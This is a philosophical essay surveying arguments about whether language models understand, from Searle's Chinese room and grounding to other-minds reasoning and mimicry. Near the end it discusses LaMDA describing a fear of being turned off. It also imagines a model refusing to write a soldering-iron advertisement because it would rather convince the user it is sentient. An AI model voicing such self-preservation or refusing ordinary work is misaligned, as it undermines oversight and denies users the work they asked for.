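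Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to be a grasp of connections and distinguish three tiers of it. At the lowest tier, a model has concepts. The Golden Gate Bridge, for example, may appear in a model's input as "San Francisco's most famous landmark", under a name in another language or, if the model can process images, in a photograph. To have a concept of the bridge, the model needs a feature that responds to all of these, but less strongly to other bridges and famous landmarks. The feature must also affect what the model goes on to write.

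The next tier is understanding facts about the world, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist. Such facts could have been otherwise, unlike the fact that a bachelor is unmarried, which follows from the concept of a bachelor. A model at this tier has connected its feature for Curie with its feature for physicists, and it produces the sentence about Curie because of that connection, not merely because the words often occur together. Beckmann and Queloz also include in this tier the ability to keep track of a situation as it changes.

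At the highest tier, a model has learned a compact circuit for a principle that unifies many facts, so it doesn't need to memorise them. Addition is a simple example. A table of sums for all pairs of numbers below 100 has 10,000 entries, and a model that had only this table could not add 340 and 225. A table for numbers below 1,000 has a million entries. The method children learn at school, adding column by column and carrying, works for numbers of any size.

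This is the size argument applied to a single subject, but the size argument shows only that a model must be compressing something, whereas a researcher who found the circuit for carrying would know what had replaced the table. Beckmann and Queloz also expect shallow rules to survive alongside the better mechanisms, so they recommend asking which mechanism does a particular task instead of placing the whole model on one tier. If a model added by a general method but answered questions about contract law from a patchwork of rules, simply saying that it understands or that it doesn't would be misleading.

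### When a pattern stands for something

All three tiers depend on features that represent things, and it is easy to find patterns that merely correlate with them. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that any system that predicts text well will contain quantities that correlate with whatever the text is about. Some philosophers think such correlation is nearly enough for representation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a long tradition that explains representation in terms of carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire and a thermometer about temperature. On the simplest version of this view, nothing special prevents a language model from representing the world. But smoke does not represent fire in a sense that helps explain how the smoke behaves, so carrying information is not enough for that kind of representation.

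Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) sets three conditions that activations in a model must meet to count as representing a property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural.

The activations must carry information about grammatical number. Harding tests for this with a probe, a small model trained to predict from the activations whether the number is singular or plural, and then tested on new sentences. If singular and plural are equally common, someone who knows nothing about a sentence has one bit of uncertainty about its number. If the probe's average penalty on the new sentences is 0.2, calculated like the penalty in a language model's training but in bits, the activations carry at least 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 bits of information about number. They may carry more, since a better probe might have a lower penalty.

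The model must also use the information. Harding gives the sentence "The man with the children ... at us", in which a model should prefer "waves" to "wave" for the missing word. If it does so because it represents the man as singular, then removing the information about number from its activations should make the two verbs about equally likely. It is hard to remove only that information, because the same activations also carry information about the sentence's structure, and damaging that could affect the answer too. Nobody knows exactly how the rest of the model uses the activations either, so Harding requires that the intervention make every plausible probe less certain.

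Finally, it must be possible for an activation to misrepresent a word. Otherwise, we couldn't say that a model rejected "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because an activation represented the noun "waltzes" as a verb and the rest of the model treated it as one.

Harding offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the condition about error, arguing that a test for representation need not mention error because representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves. It also objects that Harding ties each representation to a particular task, which makes the resulting explanations less general.

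Whichever version one prefers, it is easy to satisfy. The metal strip in an old thermostat carries information about the room's temperature, the thermostat uses that information to switch the heating, and the strip misrepresents the room's temperature if someone holds a match to it. So meeting Harding's conditions can show that part of a system represents something, but not that the system understands. To judge that, Beckmann and Queloz would ask how many different things the representation connects.

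### Standards for belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) make the more demanding requirement that a model have an internal marker distinguishing sentences it takes to be true from those it takes to be false. They propose four standards, each of which a model can meet to varying degrees.

The marker should be accurate on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. We start with easy matters for the same reason that someone interpreting an unknown language starts with sentences about whether it is raining. Accuracy is not enough, however. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier examined probes that other researchers trained to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true. The training sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and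 Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, so the probes had been detecting something other than truth. The accuracy fell even though Herrmann and Levinstein let the probes train on some other negated sentences.

The marker should also be coherent. If it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true and "the cup is not to the right of the dog" as false. Researchers can check this even where they don't know the truth. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent believer will not hold that the number is both even and odd. Coherence is not sufficient either, because other properties, such as being believed by most Westerners, behave in much the same way.

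Uniformity means that the same marker, read in the same way, works across all subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. If it worked only for numbers, it would probably mark something about numbers rather than truth. The model must also use the marker to produce its text, as in Harding's account. A marker that met all four standards well would be good evidence that the model keeps track of what is true, and there is no obvious reason why a collection of unconnected shallow rules would do that.

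### Whether people would pass

Block considered what he would say if human beings turned out to work like his machine. He wasn't sure. He thought "intelligence" might refer to whatever kind of processing people do, in which case the machine would be intelligent. But he found it absurd to suppose that someone had long ago recorded his conversations and put them in his brain, and he added that the experiments of cognitive psychology, though crude, were overwhelming evidence against it.

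The size argument supports him. Aaronson puts the brain at about 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons. Even if each stored 100 bits, the brain would hold 10^16 bits, 10,000 times too few to store a yes or no for every 20-token prompt in the earlier example. So we can rule out that a person is a lookup table in the same way we can for a language model, without explaining how either works.

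People would do less well by the other standards if we applied them strictly. Aaronson borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Many people who are asked whether 43 × 37 = 1591 can soon say yes, since it is 40² − 3². The same people may have no idea if asked for the prime factors of 1591, although the correct answers to the two questions have the same content. They would fail a rule that a belief must not depend on how one asks about it. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that human beliefs are not perfectly coherent but say they are coherent enough for the notion of belief to be useful. Many adults who can divide fractions would also fall short of Beckmann and Queloz's highest tier, because they remember the procedure but not the principle behind it.

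Nobody knows whether people would meet some of these standards. Harding's test of use would involve removing one piece of information from a person's brain and leaving everything else unchanged. Nor do we know whether the brain marks truths about cities and truths about numbers in the same way. People may meet these standards, but we credit one another with beliefs without having checked.

Herrmann and Levinstein agree, and note that many theories of belief do not require an internal marker of truth. They recommend looking inside language models because the evidence we can get about models differs from the evidence we can get about people. We can find out which of two claims a person thinks more likely by offering her a dollar if the one she picks turns out to be true. A model has no use for the dollar, but we can read and change its activations much more easily than a person's brain activity.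 They also argued that models had few ways to act on the world, though this argument is weaker now than in 2024 because models now carry out long tasks as agents. They doubt that behaviour alone will reveal stable beliefs in a model, but this judgement depends on the evidence we can get from current systems and could change as the systems do.

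## The view that no mechanism found inside would count

Herrmann and Levinstein recommend looking inside language models because they expect to learn something there. Some philosophers think that nothing found inside a computer could show that it understands. If these philosophers are right, it hardly matters that we don't know how language models work, since even someone who could fully explain how one works should say that it understands nothing.

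### Leibniz's mill

In *Monadology* (1714), Leibniz imagines a machine that can think, feel and perceive, enlarged in proportion until we can walk into it as we would into a mill. Inside we would find only "parts that work upon one another", and nothing that explains a perception. He concludes that perceptions belong to simple substances, which have no parts, and not to machines. By a perception he means any state in which one thing represents many, conscious or not, so his argument covers representation as well as feeling.

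Readers disagree about how Leibniz's mill argument works. Duncan reports in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism* that some think it is about what mechanisms can explain, while others think it is about the unity of the perceiver. Lodge (2014) discusses three earlier interpretations and adds his own.

Leibniz's mill argument is weak if it is about explanation. A visitor walking through an enlarged pocket calculator would see switches flipping other switches, and no addition. Once someone told her which switches stood for which digits, she could watch the calculator carry a one. She had only lacked the right description, like the observer in Dennett's example who predicted every cell in the Game of Life without noticing that the pattern was running a chess game. Interpretability researchers try to supply such descriptions for language models. Leibniz could reply that perception, unlike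 addition, can never be explained by describing moving parts, but the mill example does not show this.

If Leibniz's argument is about the unity of perception, a better description of the mechanism won't answer it. A woman who sees a red cup on a table sees the colour, the shape and the table together, whereas each part of a machine registers only some of this. Leibniz held that whatever has the whole perception must have no parts. This premise rules out machines, but it needs at least as much defence as the conclusion that machines can't perceive.

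On both readings, the argument applies to brains too. In an enlarged brain, we would find cells passing chemicals and electrical charges to each other. Leibniz would have agreed, because he thought that no material thing perceives. But anyone who believes that people understand things with their brains cannot use the argument against computers alone.

### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) accepts that people are machines and that they think. But he argues against what he calls strong AI, the claim that a computer literally understands if it has the right program.

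His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't mention whether he ate it, but a program with stored information about restaurants can answer that he did not.

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines that he is locked in a room. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him how to match characters by their shapes and which ones to hand back in response to the third batch. He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch a script (background information about restaurants), the second a story, the third questions, the characters he hands back answers, and the rules a program. He also answers questions about stories in English. In time, to someone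 who sees only the answers, his Chinese ones look as good as a native speaker's and as good as his English ones. But he understands only the English stories. Since he does everything a computer running the program does, Searle concludes that the computer doesn't understand the Chinese stories either.

Block's argument excluded only lookup tables, but Searle's is meant to exclude every program, because a person could follow any set of rules about shapes without learning what the shapes mean. The man in Searle's Chinese room has the whole program in front of him, in a language he reads, and still doesn't understand Chinese. On this view, we should conclude that a language model doesn't understand even if developers published every weight and interpretability researchers finished their work.

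Searle's point holds despite the objection that the man has the rules but no explanation of why they work, much like someone who has downloaded a model's weights. If a colleague gave him an explanation and pointed out which marks stand for hamburgers, he would begin to learn some Chinese, but he would learn it from the colleague and not from running the program.

### Whether the whole system understands

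The best-known reply to Searle is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stock of characters, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that if the man memorised the rules and the characters, did the calculations in his head and worked outdoors, the whole system would be inside him and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

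Some defenders of the reply say that the man then contains two systems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle objects that the English system knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese system knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". He argues that anyone who insists the Chinese system understands because its answers are good is assuming what is in dispute. He adds that the stomach can also be described as processing information, yet nobody thinks it understands anything.

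Searle is right that the reply does not prove that the system understands, but he is wrong to infer that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, no system inside him can. A person's visual system works out distances by comparing the images from her two eyes, even if she can't do the geometry herself. If we ask the man in Chinese whether he understands Chinese, he will write that he does. Searle relies instead on what the man would tell us in English, which is good evidence about the man but not obviously about the system. His comparison with the stomach is also poor because, unlike the system, a stomach cannot answer questions about restaurants.

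It is also hard to imagine this man accurately. To run gpt-oss-120b in his head, he would have to memorise all its weights. Each token uses only a small share of the weights, but at one multiplication per second, without sleep, he would still need around 160 years per token. We may learn little about him from our intuitions about ordinary people who follow rules they don't understand.

Other critics proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle replies that the camera only gives the man more characters, and that he doesn't know some of the characters he hands back move the robot's legs. Still others proposed a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. In Searle's version, the man follows rules for turning valves in a network of water pipes, where each connection corresponds to a synapse, until the answer comes out. Searle finds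 it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese.

### The causal powers of the brain

If the pipes reproduce the pattern of firing in a Chinese speaker's brain and understand nothing, the brain must have something that the pipes lack. Searle calls this its causal powers. He thinks that understanding is a biological product, like milk or the sugar that plants make by photosynthesis, and that it depends on what the brain is made of and not only on the pattern of its activity. A computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and he sees no reason why a simulation of understanding should understand. (A simulated calculator, on the other hand, really does give the right sums. Searle would say that it only produces marks that we read as numbers.)

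Neurons are also parts that push one another, so the argument exempts the brain only if the brain has these powers. In a familiar variation on the Chinese room, the connections in a Chinese speaker's brain fail, and a tiny attendant carries the chemicals from neuron to neuron, following rules about which to move and when. The attendant need not understand Chinese, but it is natural to say that the speaker still does. Searle's defenders can answer that real chemicals are still at work in her brain, whereas the room contains only marks on paper. That may be so, but then the failure of the man in the room to understand Chinese is not enough by itself to show that the whole system doesn't understand it.

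Searle never says which powers matter. He allows that Martians might have them even though their brains are made of different stuff, and calls this "an empirical question", like whether photosynthesis is possible with a different chemistry. We can test for photosynthesis by measuring the sugar it produces. But if good answers don't count as a sign of understanding, it is unclear what we should measure in a Martian.

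The gap also limits what Searle can conclude about actual computers. His argument shows at most that running a program is not sufficient for understanding. A data centre also has electrical and chemical properties, and we cannot know that these lack the relevant powers without knowing what those powers are. Searle dismisses stones and water pipes as the wrong kind of stuff, but gives no test that would exclude silicon chips. So even someone who knew everything about the program could not confidently deny that a language model understands without knowledge of the brain that nobody has.

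Searle thinks we can judge whether a machine understands before we know how it works inside. If a robot behaved just like a person over a wide range of situations, he says, it would be rational to suppose that it had a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it, but we should drop that idea once we learned that a program accounted for its behaviour. For Searle, then, ignorance of the mechanism can justify crediting a machine with understanding, which is nearly the reverse of the sceptical argument that ignorance prevents any judgement. When critics asked how he knew that other people understand anything, he answered that he was asking what we attribute to them, not how we know that they have it.

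### The octopus and the dictionary

The characters in the room mean hamburgers to the people outside, but the man has nothing that connects them with hamburgers. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad treated this missing connection as a separate problem. He asked whether anyone could learn Chinese from a dictionary that explained Chinese words only in Chinese. Each entry would lead the learner to more characters and never to the world. Whatever connects the characters to the world is called grounding.

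In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar thought to language models, using an example that *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells. Two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands telegraph each other through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. It has never encountered a coconut on land or learned what people use the word for, so its messages about coconuts mean something only to the castaways.

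Bender and Koller expected the octopus to give itself away when a castaway asked, for example, how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2023 that language models often answered such questions plausibly. Models also have far more to learn from. The octopus heard only two people, while the models' training text includes a good deal about levers and ropes. So the argument now has to be that the answers would lack meaning however good they were. No test of behaviour could support or refute that claim.

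Bender and Koller understand meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, and text records only the words. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* makes a related argument that a word can have many interpretations ("bank" may refer to a river's edge or a place to keep money), and that only the speaker's intentions settle which is right. The paper holds that a model trained only on text has no information about the things its words might refer to, so it lacks the attitudes it would need to mean anything by them.

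This view is too strong, because text carries plenty of information about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people wrote it while dealing with the world, which affected what they wrote. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can think and talk about it because we learned about it from others, who may have learned about it the same way. Coelho Mollo and Millière see a language model as one more link in such a chain. But a model trained only on text depends on people's words for everything, whereas a person has also handled objects and felt rain.

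Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that adding cameras would not by itself fix this. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding, and say that only one, which they call referential grounding, connects a representation with the thing it represents. Associating "football" with stored images of a pitch and the feeling of kicking only connects one representation with others. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a model trained to predict the next few seconds of such recordings. This model would have rich associations between words, sights and movements, and much more information about the world than a language model has. But it would still learn from records of other people's lives, so its contact with the world would be no more direct than a language model's.

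If understanding requires direct contact with things, the brain has a similar problem, because it receives electrical pulses from the eyes and ears, not the things themselves. Coconuts cause some of those pulses, but they also cause, less directly, text about coconuts. The brain can also send out pulses of its own and find out what happens, which a model that only reads cannot do. This difference does not apply to robots whose developers train vision, language and movement together.

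### How training could connect a model with the world

Information alone is not enough for representation, as the example of smoke and fire showed. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the published version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper, sets two conditions. An inner state must carry information about something in the world, and it must have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information. For example, some neurons in the visual system respond to edges, and evolution kept them because detecting edges was useful. Since detecting edges is their function, a response when no edge is there is an error. Smoke has no such function, so it cannot misrepresent fire.

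Training a model to predict text first gives it the function of predicting the next token, and it fails at that only when it gets the token wrong. Developers then train it further, commonly by having people rank several of its answers to a question, partly by whether the answers are true. A second model learns to predict these rankings, and the developers use its scores to adjust the first model's weights. Inner states that help produce true answers tend to survive this training. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, some of these states thereby acquire the function of carrying information about the world, and the model can misrepresent the world when they go wrong.

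In a 2026 summary for a philosophy blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that prediction alone may sometimes be enough. A model predicts legal moves in a board game better if it tracks the position, so training may favour internal states that track it.

However, people who rank answers reward what they believe to be true. A state that tracks the raters' beliefs would therefore do as well in training as one that tracks the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that a state can have a function and often fail at it, as when prey animals flee from predators that aren't there. That explains how errors are possible, but not whether the state's function is to track the facts or the raters' beliefs. The problem is smaller when the reward depends on a check that doesn't involve opinion, such as whether a program runs.

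Others reject the account more broadly. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, accepts that referential grounding is the relevant kind but holds that the problem remains unsolved. A reader of the blog post, Wojciech Kryszak, objected that engineers also tune simple machine controllers until the controllers' inner states guide successful behaviour. This objection would be serious if grounding were the same as understanding, but Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that it is. They say a model could have states about the world without understanding language or having a mind, so their account answers the claim that nothing in a language model could be about coconuts, but doesn't show that the model understands what a coconut is.

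### Trained only to predict

Many people reach the same negative verdict with a shorter argument. They say that developers train a language model to predict the next token, so all it can do is predict tokens, and predicting tokens is not understanding. The idea is older than these models. In 1958 the philosopher Peter Winch wrote that understanding Chinese does not mean having a firm grasp of how probable its various words are.

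Beckmann and Queloz cite philosophers including Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, for the reply that a training objective does not settle how a model meets it. Suppose we reward a system for predicting the next entry in a harbour's tide tables. It could memorise past tables and copy the most similar stretch, or it could work out the positions of the moon and sun. Either way it is "only predicting the next number", but that description leaves out the difference we care about. If the second method makes fewer errors, it also earns more reward.

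The short argument would apply to people too. Natural selection favoured our ancestors' brains for their effects on survival and reproduction, but nobody infers that a brain can do nothing else. Defenders may say that human understanding helped our ancestors survive, whereas a model can predict text without any. But it is disputed whether a model can predict text as well as current ones do without understanding, and the training objective alone cannot settle that. This reply removes a reason for denying that models understand, but it does not show what any model has learned. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have inner representations of the world, but find the evidence inconclusive on whether the models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

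### One finding, several verdicts

Suppose researchers give a model the story of the burned hamburger and find a feature that is active when the customer has not eaten. When they suppress the feature, the model answers that he ate the hamburger. Leibniz would call this one more part acting on other parts, and Searle would call it one more operation on symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière would say that the feature represented something in the world if training had kept it because it carried information about such events, but they would still not infer that the model understood the story. Beckmann and Queloz would count the feature towards understanding if it connected the facts of the story in the right way.

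They would all accept the same experimental result and disagree about what it shows. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that their own case depends on combining experimental findings with a theory of what understanding is. Without such a theory, a finding can still refute someone who denies understanding on the basis of a claim about the mechanism, for example that the model uses only counts of which words follow which. It cannot refute Searle, who would give the same answer whatever the mechanism was. The debate over whether Claude is conscious faces a similar difficulty. A neuroscientist who found a corresponding pattern in a reader's brain would also need a theory to conclude from it that the reader understood the story, but she would be less likely to notice this because everyone already agrees that the reader did.

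## Whether our reasons for crediting other people apply to machines

People judged whether others understood things for thousands of years before anyone knew what a neuron was, so neuroscience can't be what justifies these judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* describes several accounts of what might justify them. One appeals to our own case, another to the best explanation of behaviour, and a third to the meaning of words like "pain" and "understand". Each of these three relies on something besides behaviour, and a language model may lack it.

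The encyclopedia also distinguishes two kinds of doubt. We are often unsure what someone else is thinking, but we can also doubt whether other people have thoughts at all. A teacher marking a test on fractions has only the first kind of doubt. She wants to know whether a pupil has understood a rule, and she takes for granted that pupils can understand things. People disagree about whether language models can understand anything, so a test that works for pupils may not work for a model.

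### Reasoning from one's own case

In 1865, John Stuart Mill asked how he knew that the "walking and speaking figures" around him had minds. He answered that they had bodies like his and behaved as he did, and he knew that in his own case a body came before any feelings and feelings caused the behaviour. The same reasoning applies to understanding. A woman who knows that she gets fractions right because she has grasped the rule supposes that her neighbour, who also gets them right, has grasped it too.

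Critics object that Mill generalises from a single case. Philosophy Talk's *The Problem of Other Minds* compares this to seeing a box of tissues on the front seat of one car and concluding that two hundred similar cars on the motorway have one too. The philosopher Alec Hyslop has a good answer. He agrees that we can't infer similar causes from similar behaviour, because another person's behaviour might have a different cause from ours. But similar causes do have similar effects, so if states of a woman's body cause her thoughts, similar states in other bodies should cause similar thoughts. One case may be enough to establish that link, just as a chemist who has carefully measured the melting point of one sample of pure tin does not need to measure two hundred.

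Hyslop's version requires a reason to think that whatever is in other people's heads is the same sort of thing as what is in our own, though it doesn't require any knowledge of neurons. We have that reason for people but not for a language model, because it has no body like ours. That leaves only Mill's premise about outward signs, which by itself supports only an inference from similar effects to similar causes, and Hyslop rejects that inference.

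Another form of the argument seems to suit language models better. In a passage that Matthews (1998) quotes, the philosopher Norman Malcolm mentions a version, due to Price, that compares one's own language with the noises and signs that others produce. A chatbot does better than a baby by this standard. But this still means inferring similar causes from similar effects, which was much safer when only people produced paragraphs.

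### The best explanation

Physicists believe that electrons exist because this best explains what they observe. Robert Pargetter argued in 1984 that we have the same kind of reason to believe in other minds. He considered three rival explanations of how other people behave: that God controls them like puppets, that he alone has mental states that cause his behaviour, and that other people have mental states entirely unlike his. He found all three implausible. This kind of argument is now a widely accepted answer to the question of how we know that other people have minds, and the philosopher David Chalmers thinks we are unlikely to get a better one.

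The argument does not depend on similar bodies, so it can extend to other species and, in principle, to machines. Another philosopher, Andrew Melnyk, objects that behaviour alone would not lead people to believe in minds unless they knew something about their own minds. That is probably true, but people who talk to chatbots have this knowledge.

The premise that rival explanations are implausible fails for a language model, or at least needs a fresh defence. Developers trained the model to produce the sort of text that people produce, and this might explain why it sounds like someone who understands. Pargetter's third rival explanation is also more plausible for a model than for a neighbour. A model might have inner states that serve some of the functions of understanding but have little in common with ours.

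### Behaviour as a criterion

Mill and Pargetter both treat the mind as something hidden that causes behaviour. Malcolm, following Ludwig Wittgenstein, thought this was a mistake. He denied that anyone learns what thoughts and feelings are from her own case. If "pain" got its meaning from something only one person could observe, there would be no difference between her using the word correctly and merely thinking she had. We learn such words from other people, who also teach us when to apply them.

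Wittgenstein distinguished symptoms from criteria. A symptom is evidence that we have learned from experience to associate with something, whereas a criterion is part of what we learn when we learn the word for it. A man who clutches his leg and groans meets our criteria for being in pain, although he may be acting. A pupil meets the criteria for understanding a rule about fractions if he applies it to new fractions, corrects a classmate's mistake and notices when the rule doesn't apply. A language model can do all three in a typed conversation.

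Whether a model's behaviour is enough for us to credit it with understanding depends on how behavioural criteria work. Crispin Wright holds that we can reasonably say someone is in pain if they meet the criteria and we know of nothing that undermines that claim. On this view, we have to ask whether the way developers trained a model undermines the claim that it understands. John McDowell holds that behaviour either expresses a state of mind or only appears to, and that when it does express pain, we can perceive the pain without having to infer it. This is little help with a model, since we don't know whether its behaviour expresses understanding or only appears to.

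It is also unclear whether the conventions cover chatbots. Wittgenstein wrote that we can say only of a living human being, and of what behaves like one, that it has sensations. A chatbot behaves like a human being only in writing, and until recently nobody needed to decide whether that counts. If many people go on saying that chatbots understand, the conventions may come to include them. But it would be strange if a change in how people talk could settle whether a machine grasps how things are connected.

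Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor replied to Wittgenstein's followers that we can also be justified in using a word because it is part of the simplest and most predictive overall explanation. They agreed that children don't learn about minds by looking inward, but thought children learn to explain people's actions by their thoughts and feelings. If they are right, this view becomes the argument from the best explanation, and we again have to consider the rival explanation from training.

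### Why a little evidence is enough for people

*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) argues for treating people and machines alike. It imagines a machine that responds as well as a person in every exchange, including emotional ones. According to the paper, anyone who still doubts that the machine is conscious must be relying on metaphysical commitments from outside the interaction. It concludes that we should suspend judgement about whether they are conscious for both people and the machine, or for neither.

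But ordinary evidence can also come from outside the interaction. Suppose two pupils hand in identical, perfect answers, and one of them had the answer sheet on her desk. A teacher can question that pupil's answers and accept the other's because the teacher knows something about where the answers came from, and this requires no special metaphysical views.

We also know a lot about where other people's words come from. Suppose a stranger on a railway platform says that the last train has gone because it is Sunday. We conclude from this one sentence that she knows what trains are, could work out that a friend arriving later will be stranded, and would be surprised to see a train at midnight. We can do so because she has a brain like ours, learned her words while dealing with things and people, and needs to get home herself, and because nearly everyone who can say what she said can also do these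 other things.

Suppose that before a person spoke, we would have given odds of 1,000 to 1 that she understood the subject. A remark that is only twice as likely from someone who understands as from someone who doesn't would raise those odds to 2,000 to 1. If we had started with even odds, the same remark would raise them only to 2 to 1. We can't use our starting odds for people when we judge a language model, and we can't assume that abilities that go together in people also go together in the model.

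### The mimicry argument

The same words may also be weaker evidence of understanding when they come from a model than from a person. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, argue that what we may infer from behaviour depends on its history. They say we should assume by default that aliens who fly spacecraft, cooperate and talk to one another are conscious, even if we know almost nothing about their insides. They suppose that creatures this sophisticated evolve at least a thousand times in the observable universe. If only we and a few others were conscious, we would be inexplicably lucky. But they don't extend this default to a robot designed to resemble us, even if it greets us just as convincingly.

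The difference is mimicry. In mimicry, a receiver takes some feature of an original as a sign of something further, and a mimic has a similar feature because of how the receiver reacts to it. For example, a monarch butterfly's wing pattern indicates that it is toxic, and birds avoid it. They also avoid viceroy butterflies, which look like monarchs. A viceroy has its pattern because of how birds react to the resemblance, so the pattern is not a reliable sign that the viceroy is toxic. It may still be toxic to some predators, but we would need other evidence to know.

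Copying is mimicry only when someone's expected reaction explains it. A walker who crosses a stream on the same stones as her friend to keep her feet dry is not a mimic, because nobody's reaction explains her route. A toy that says "hello" when a child switches it on is a mimic, because the manufacturer chose the sound for children who hear it as a greeting. Schwitzgebel and Pober think language models are mimics in the same way. Someone who writes that Sacramento is the capital of California normally knows that it is. A model writes the same sentence because its developers trained it to match human text, so that readers would find its output meaningful. The model's answer would change if people had written something different, even if the world were the same, but not if the world were different and the texts were the same.

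Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that when one thing mimics another, we can't normally infer from its outward features that it has what those features indicate in the original. Many AI systems mimic the outward signs of consciousness, so we can't infer that they are conscious from signs that would be good evidence in a person. Schwitzgebel and Pober say that this removes a reason for believing that these systems are conscious but gives no reason for believing that they aren't.

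Children also learn to talk by copying adults. Schwitzgebel and Pober reply that when a child hears "blicket" in front of a new object and repeats it, she does so because she understands that the word refers to the object. They say much the same of Alex, a parrot that said "four corner paper" when it saw square pieces of paper. This reply takes the child's understanding partly for granted. Its stronger point is that the child's word and the parrot's phrase depend on what is in front of them. We can ask whether a model's answers similarly depend on anything besides human text.

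### The gaming problem

In 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine leaked his conversations with LaMDA, a language model whose replies described a fear of being turned off. Lemoine came to believe LaMDA could feel. Google called his claims "wholly unfounded" and dismissed him for violating its data security policies. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch discuss the case in an essay for the magazine Aeon, which YFile (2023) also carries.

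Andrews and Birch compare the language model LaMDA's claims to have feelings with the evidence used in research on animal pain. Scientists look for markers such as nursing a wound, or giving up something valuable to avoid a stimulus once it becomes severe enough. These markers are evidence because pain would explain them. But LaMDA's training text was full of descriptions of feelings that people had found believable. A system that continues text as a person would is likely to produce similar descriptions whether or not it feels anything. They call this gaming, and it does not require an intention to deceive.

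More insistent pleas from a model would not be better evidence that it is sentient. Andrews and Birch imagine a model that refuses to write an advertisement for a soldering iron because it would rather convince the user that it is sentient. They point out that their own essay, including this example, would soon be in some model's training text, so a model could copy the behavior. Giving the system a body would not solve the problem either. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that grimaces when a trainee doctor presses too hard, but to do this it only needs to register the pressure and produce a programmed expression.

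Octopuses and crabs have not learned from human text what people find convincing. If a crab shows many different markers of pain, the best explanation is that it feels pain. A crab can therefore give better evidence of pain than a chatbot that describes pain eloquently. For AI, Andrews and Birch want markers that a system could not game, such as the kinds of computation it performs. They hope research on distantly related animals will show which kinds matter.

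This is close to step 2 of the sceptical argument, that we can judge a system only by knowing how it produces its outputs. But Andrews and Birch have a reason to apply this requirement to language models and not to animals, and that reason also justifies exempting people. The reason depends on how developers train these models, so it would not apply to every machine whose workings are unknown.

### From consciousness to understanding

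Both arguments are about consciousness or sentience, and they apply to understanding only where the outward sign is different from what it is supposed to indicate. Schwitzgebel and Pober make this difference part of their definition of mimicry. If a boy holds up three fingers because his friend did, he has copied her, but he really is holding up three fingers. He is mimicking her only if the gesture indicates something else, such as membership of a club, and he makes it to get past the club's doorkeeper.

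Someone who imitates a person holding up three fingers is also holding up three fingers, and competent use is similar. If a machine imitates people who divide fractions correctly, and gets the right answers to new questions, it is dividing fractions correctly. The mimicry argument cannot show that this competence is only apparent. It has its full force against crediting a model with felt comprehension, because a model can easily copy the words "now I see it" from people who did see it.

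Inner grasp, the sense of understanding most in dispute, is somewhere in between. A model can copy some of the signs we often recognise it by, such as a confident tone, the right technical terms and a fluent explanation of a familiar theorem. These should count for less from a model than from a pupil. Other signs are harder to copy because their value depends on whether the answer is right. We can check a sum, unlike a report of fear, against something outside the speaker.

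### Problems that no text answers

Nobody can copy the solution to a problem from a text that doesn't contain it. Suppose a teacher invents a calendar with nine-day weeks and 41-day months, in which the year starts on the first day of a week, and asks on which day of the week the 30th of the fifth month falls. That date is day 4 × 41 + 30 = 194 of the year, and 21 full weeks take up 189 days, so it falls on the fifth day of the week. Someone who knew only how solutions usually sound could write a convincing paragraph, but would have a one in nine chance of naming the right day. The chance of guessing six such answers correctly is less than one in 500,000.

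If the teacher changes the months to 42 days, the right answer is the ninth day. The training text is the same, so if the model's answer changes correctly, the text alone can't explain the change. Something in the model must respond to the calendar in the question. Schwitzgebel and Pober's point about Sacramento applies to facts a model could only have learned in training, and much less to facts it has to work out from what the user just typed.

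A defender of the mimicry argument can answer that the model copied the method from the many explanations of remainders in human text. It probably did, but the pupil also got her method from a book or a teacher. Applying a method correctly to a case that nobody has written about is part of what we mean by having learned it. Schwitzgebel and Pober allow that a mimic may acquire the real feature in order to produce the appearance of it. In their example, the obvious way to behave reliably over evolutionary time as if one had a long-term memory is to have one. The more a receiver can detect, the harder it is to produce a convincing appearance without the real feature.

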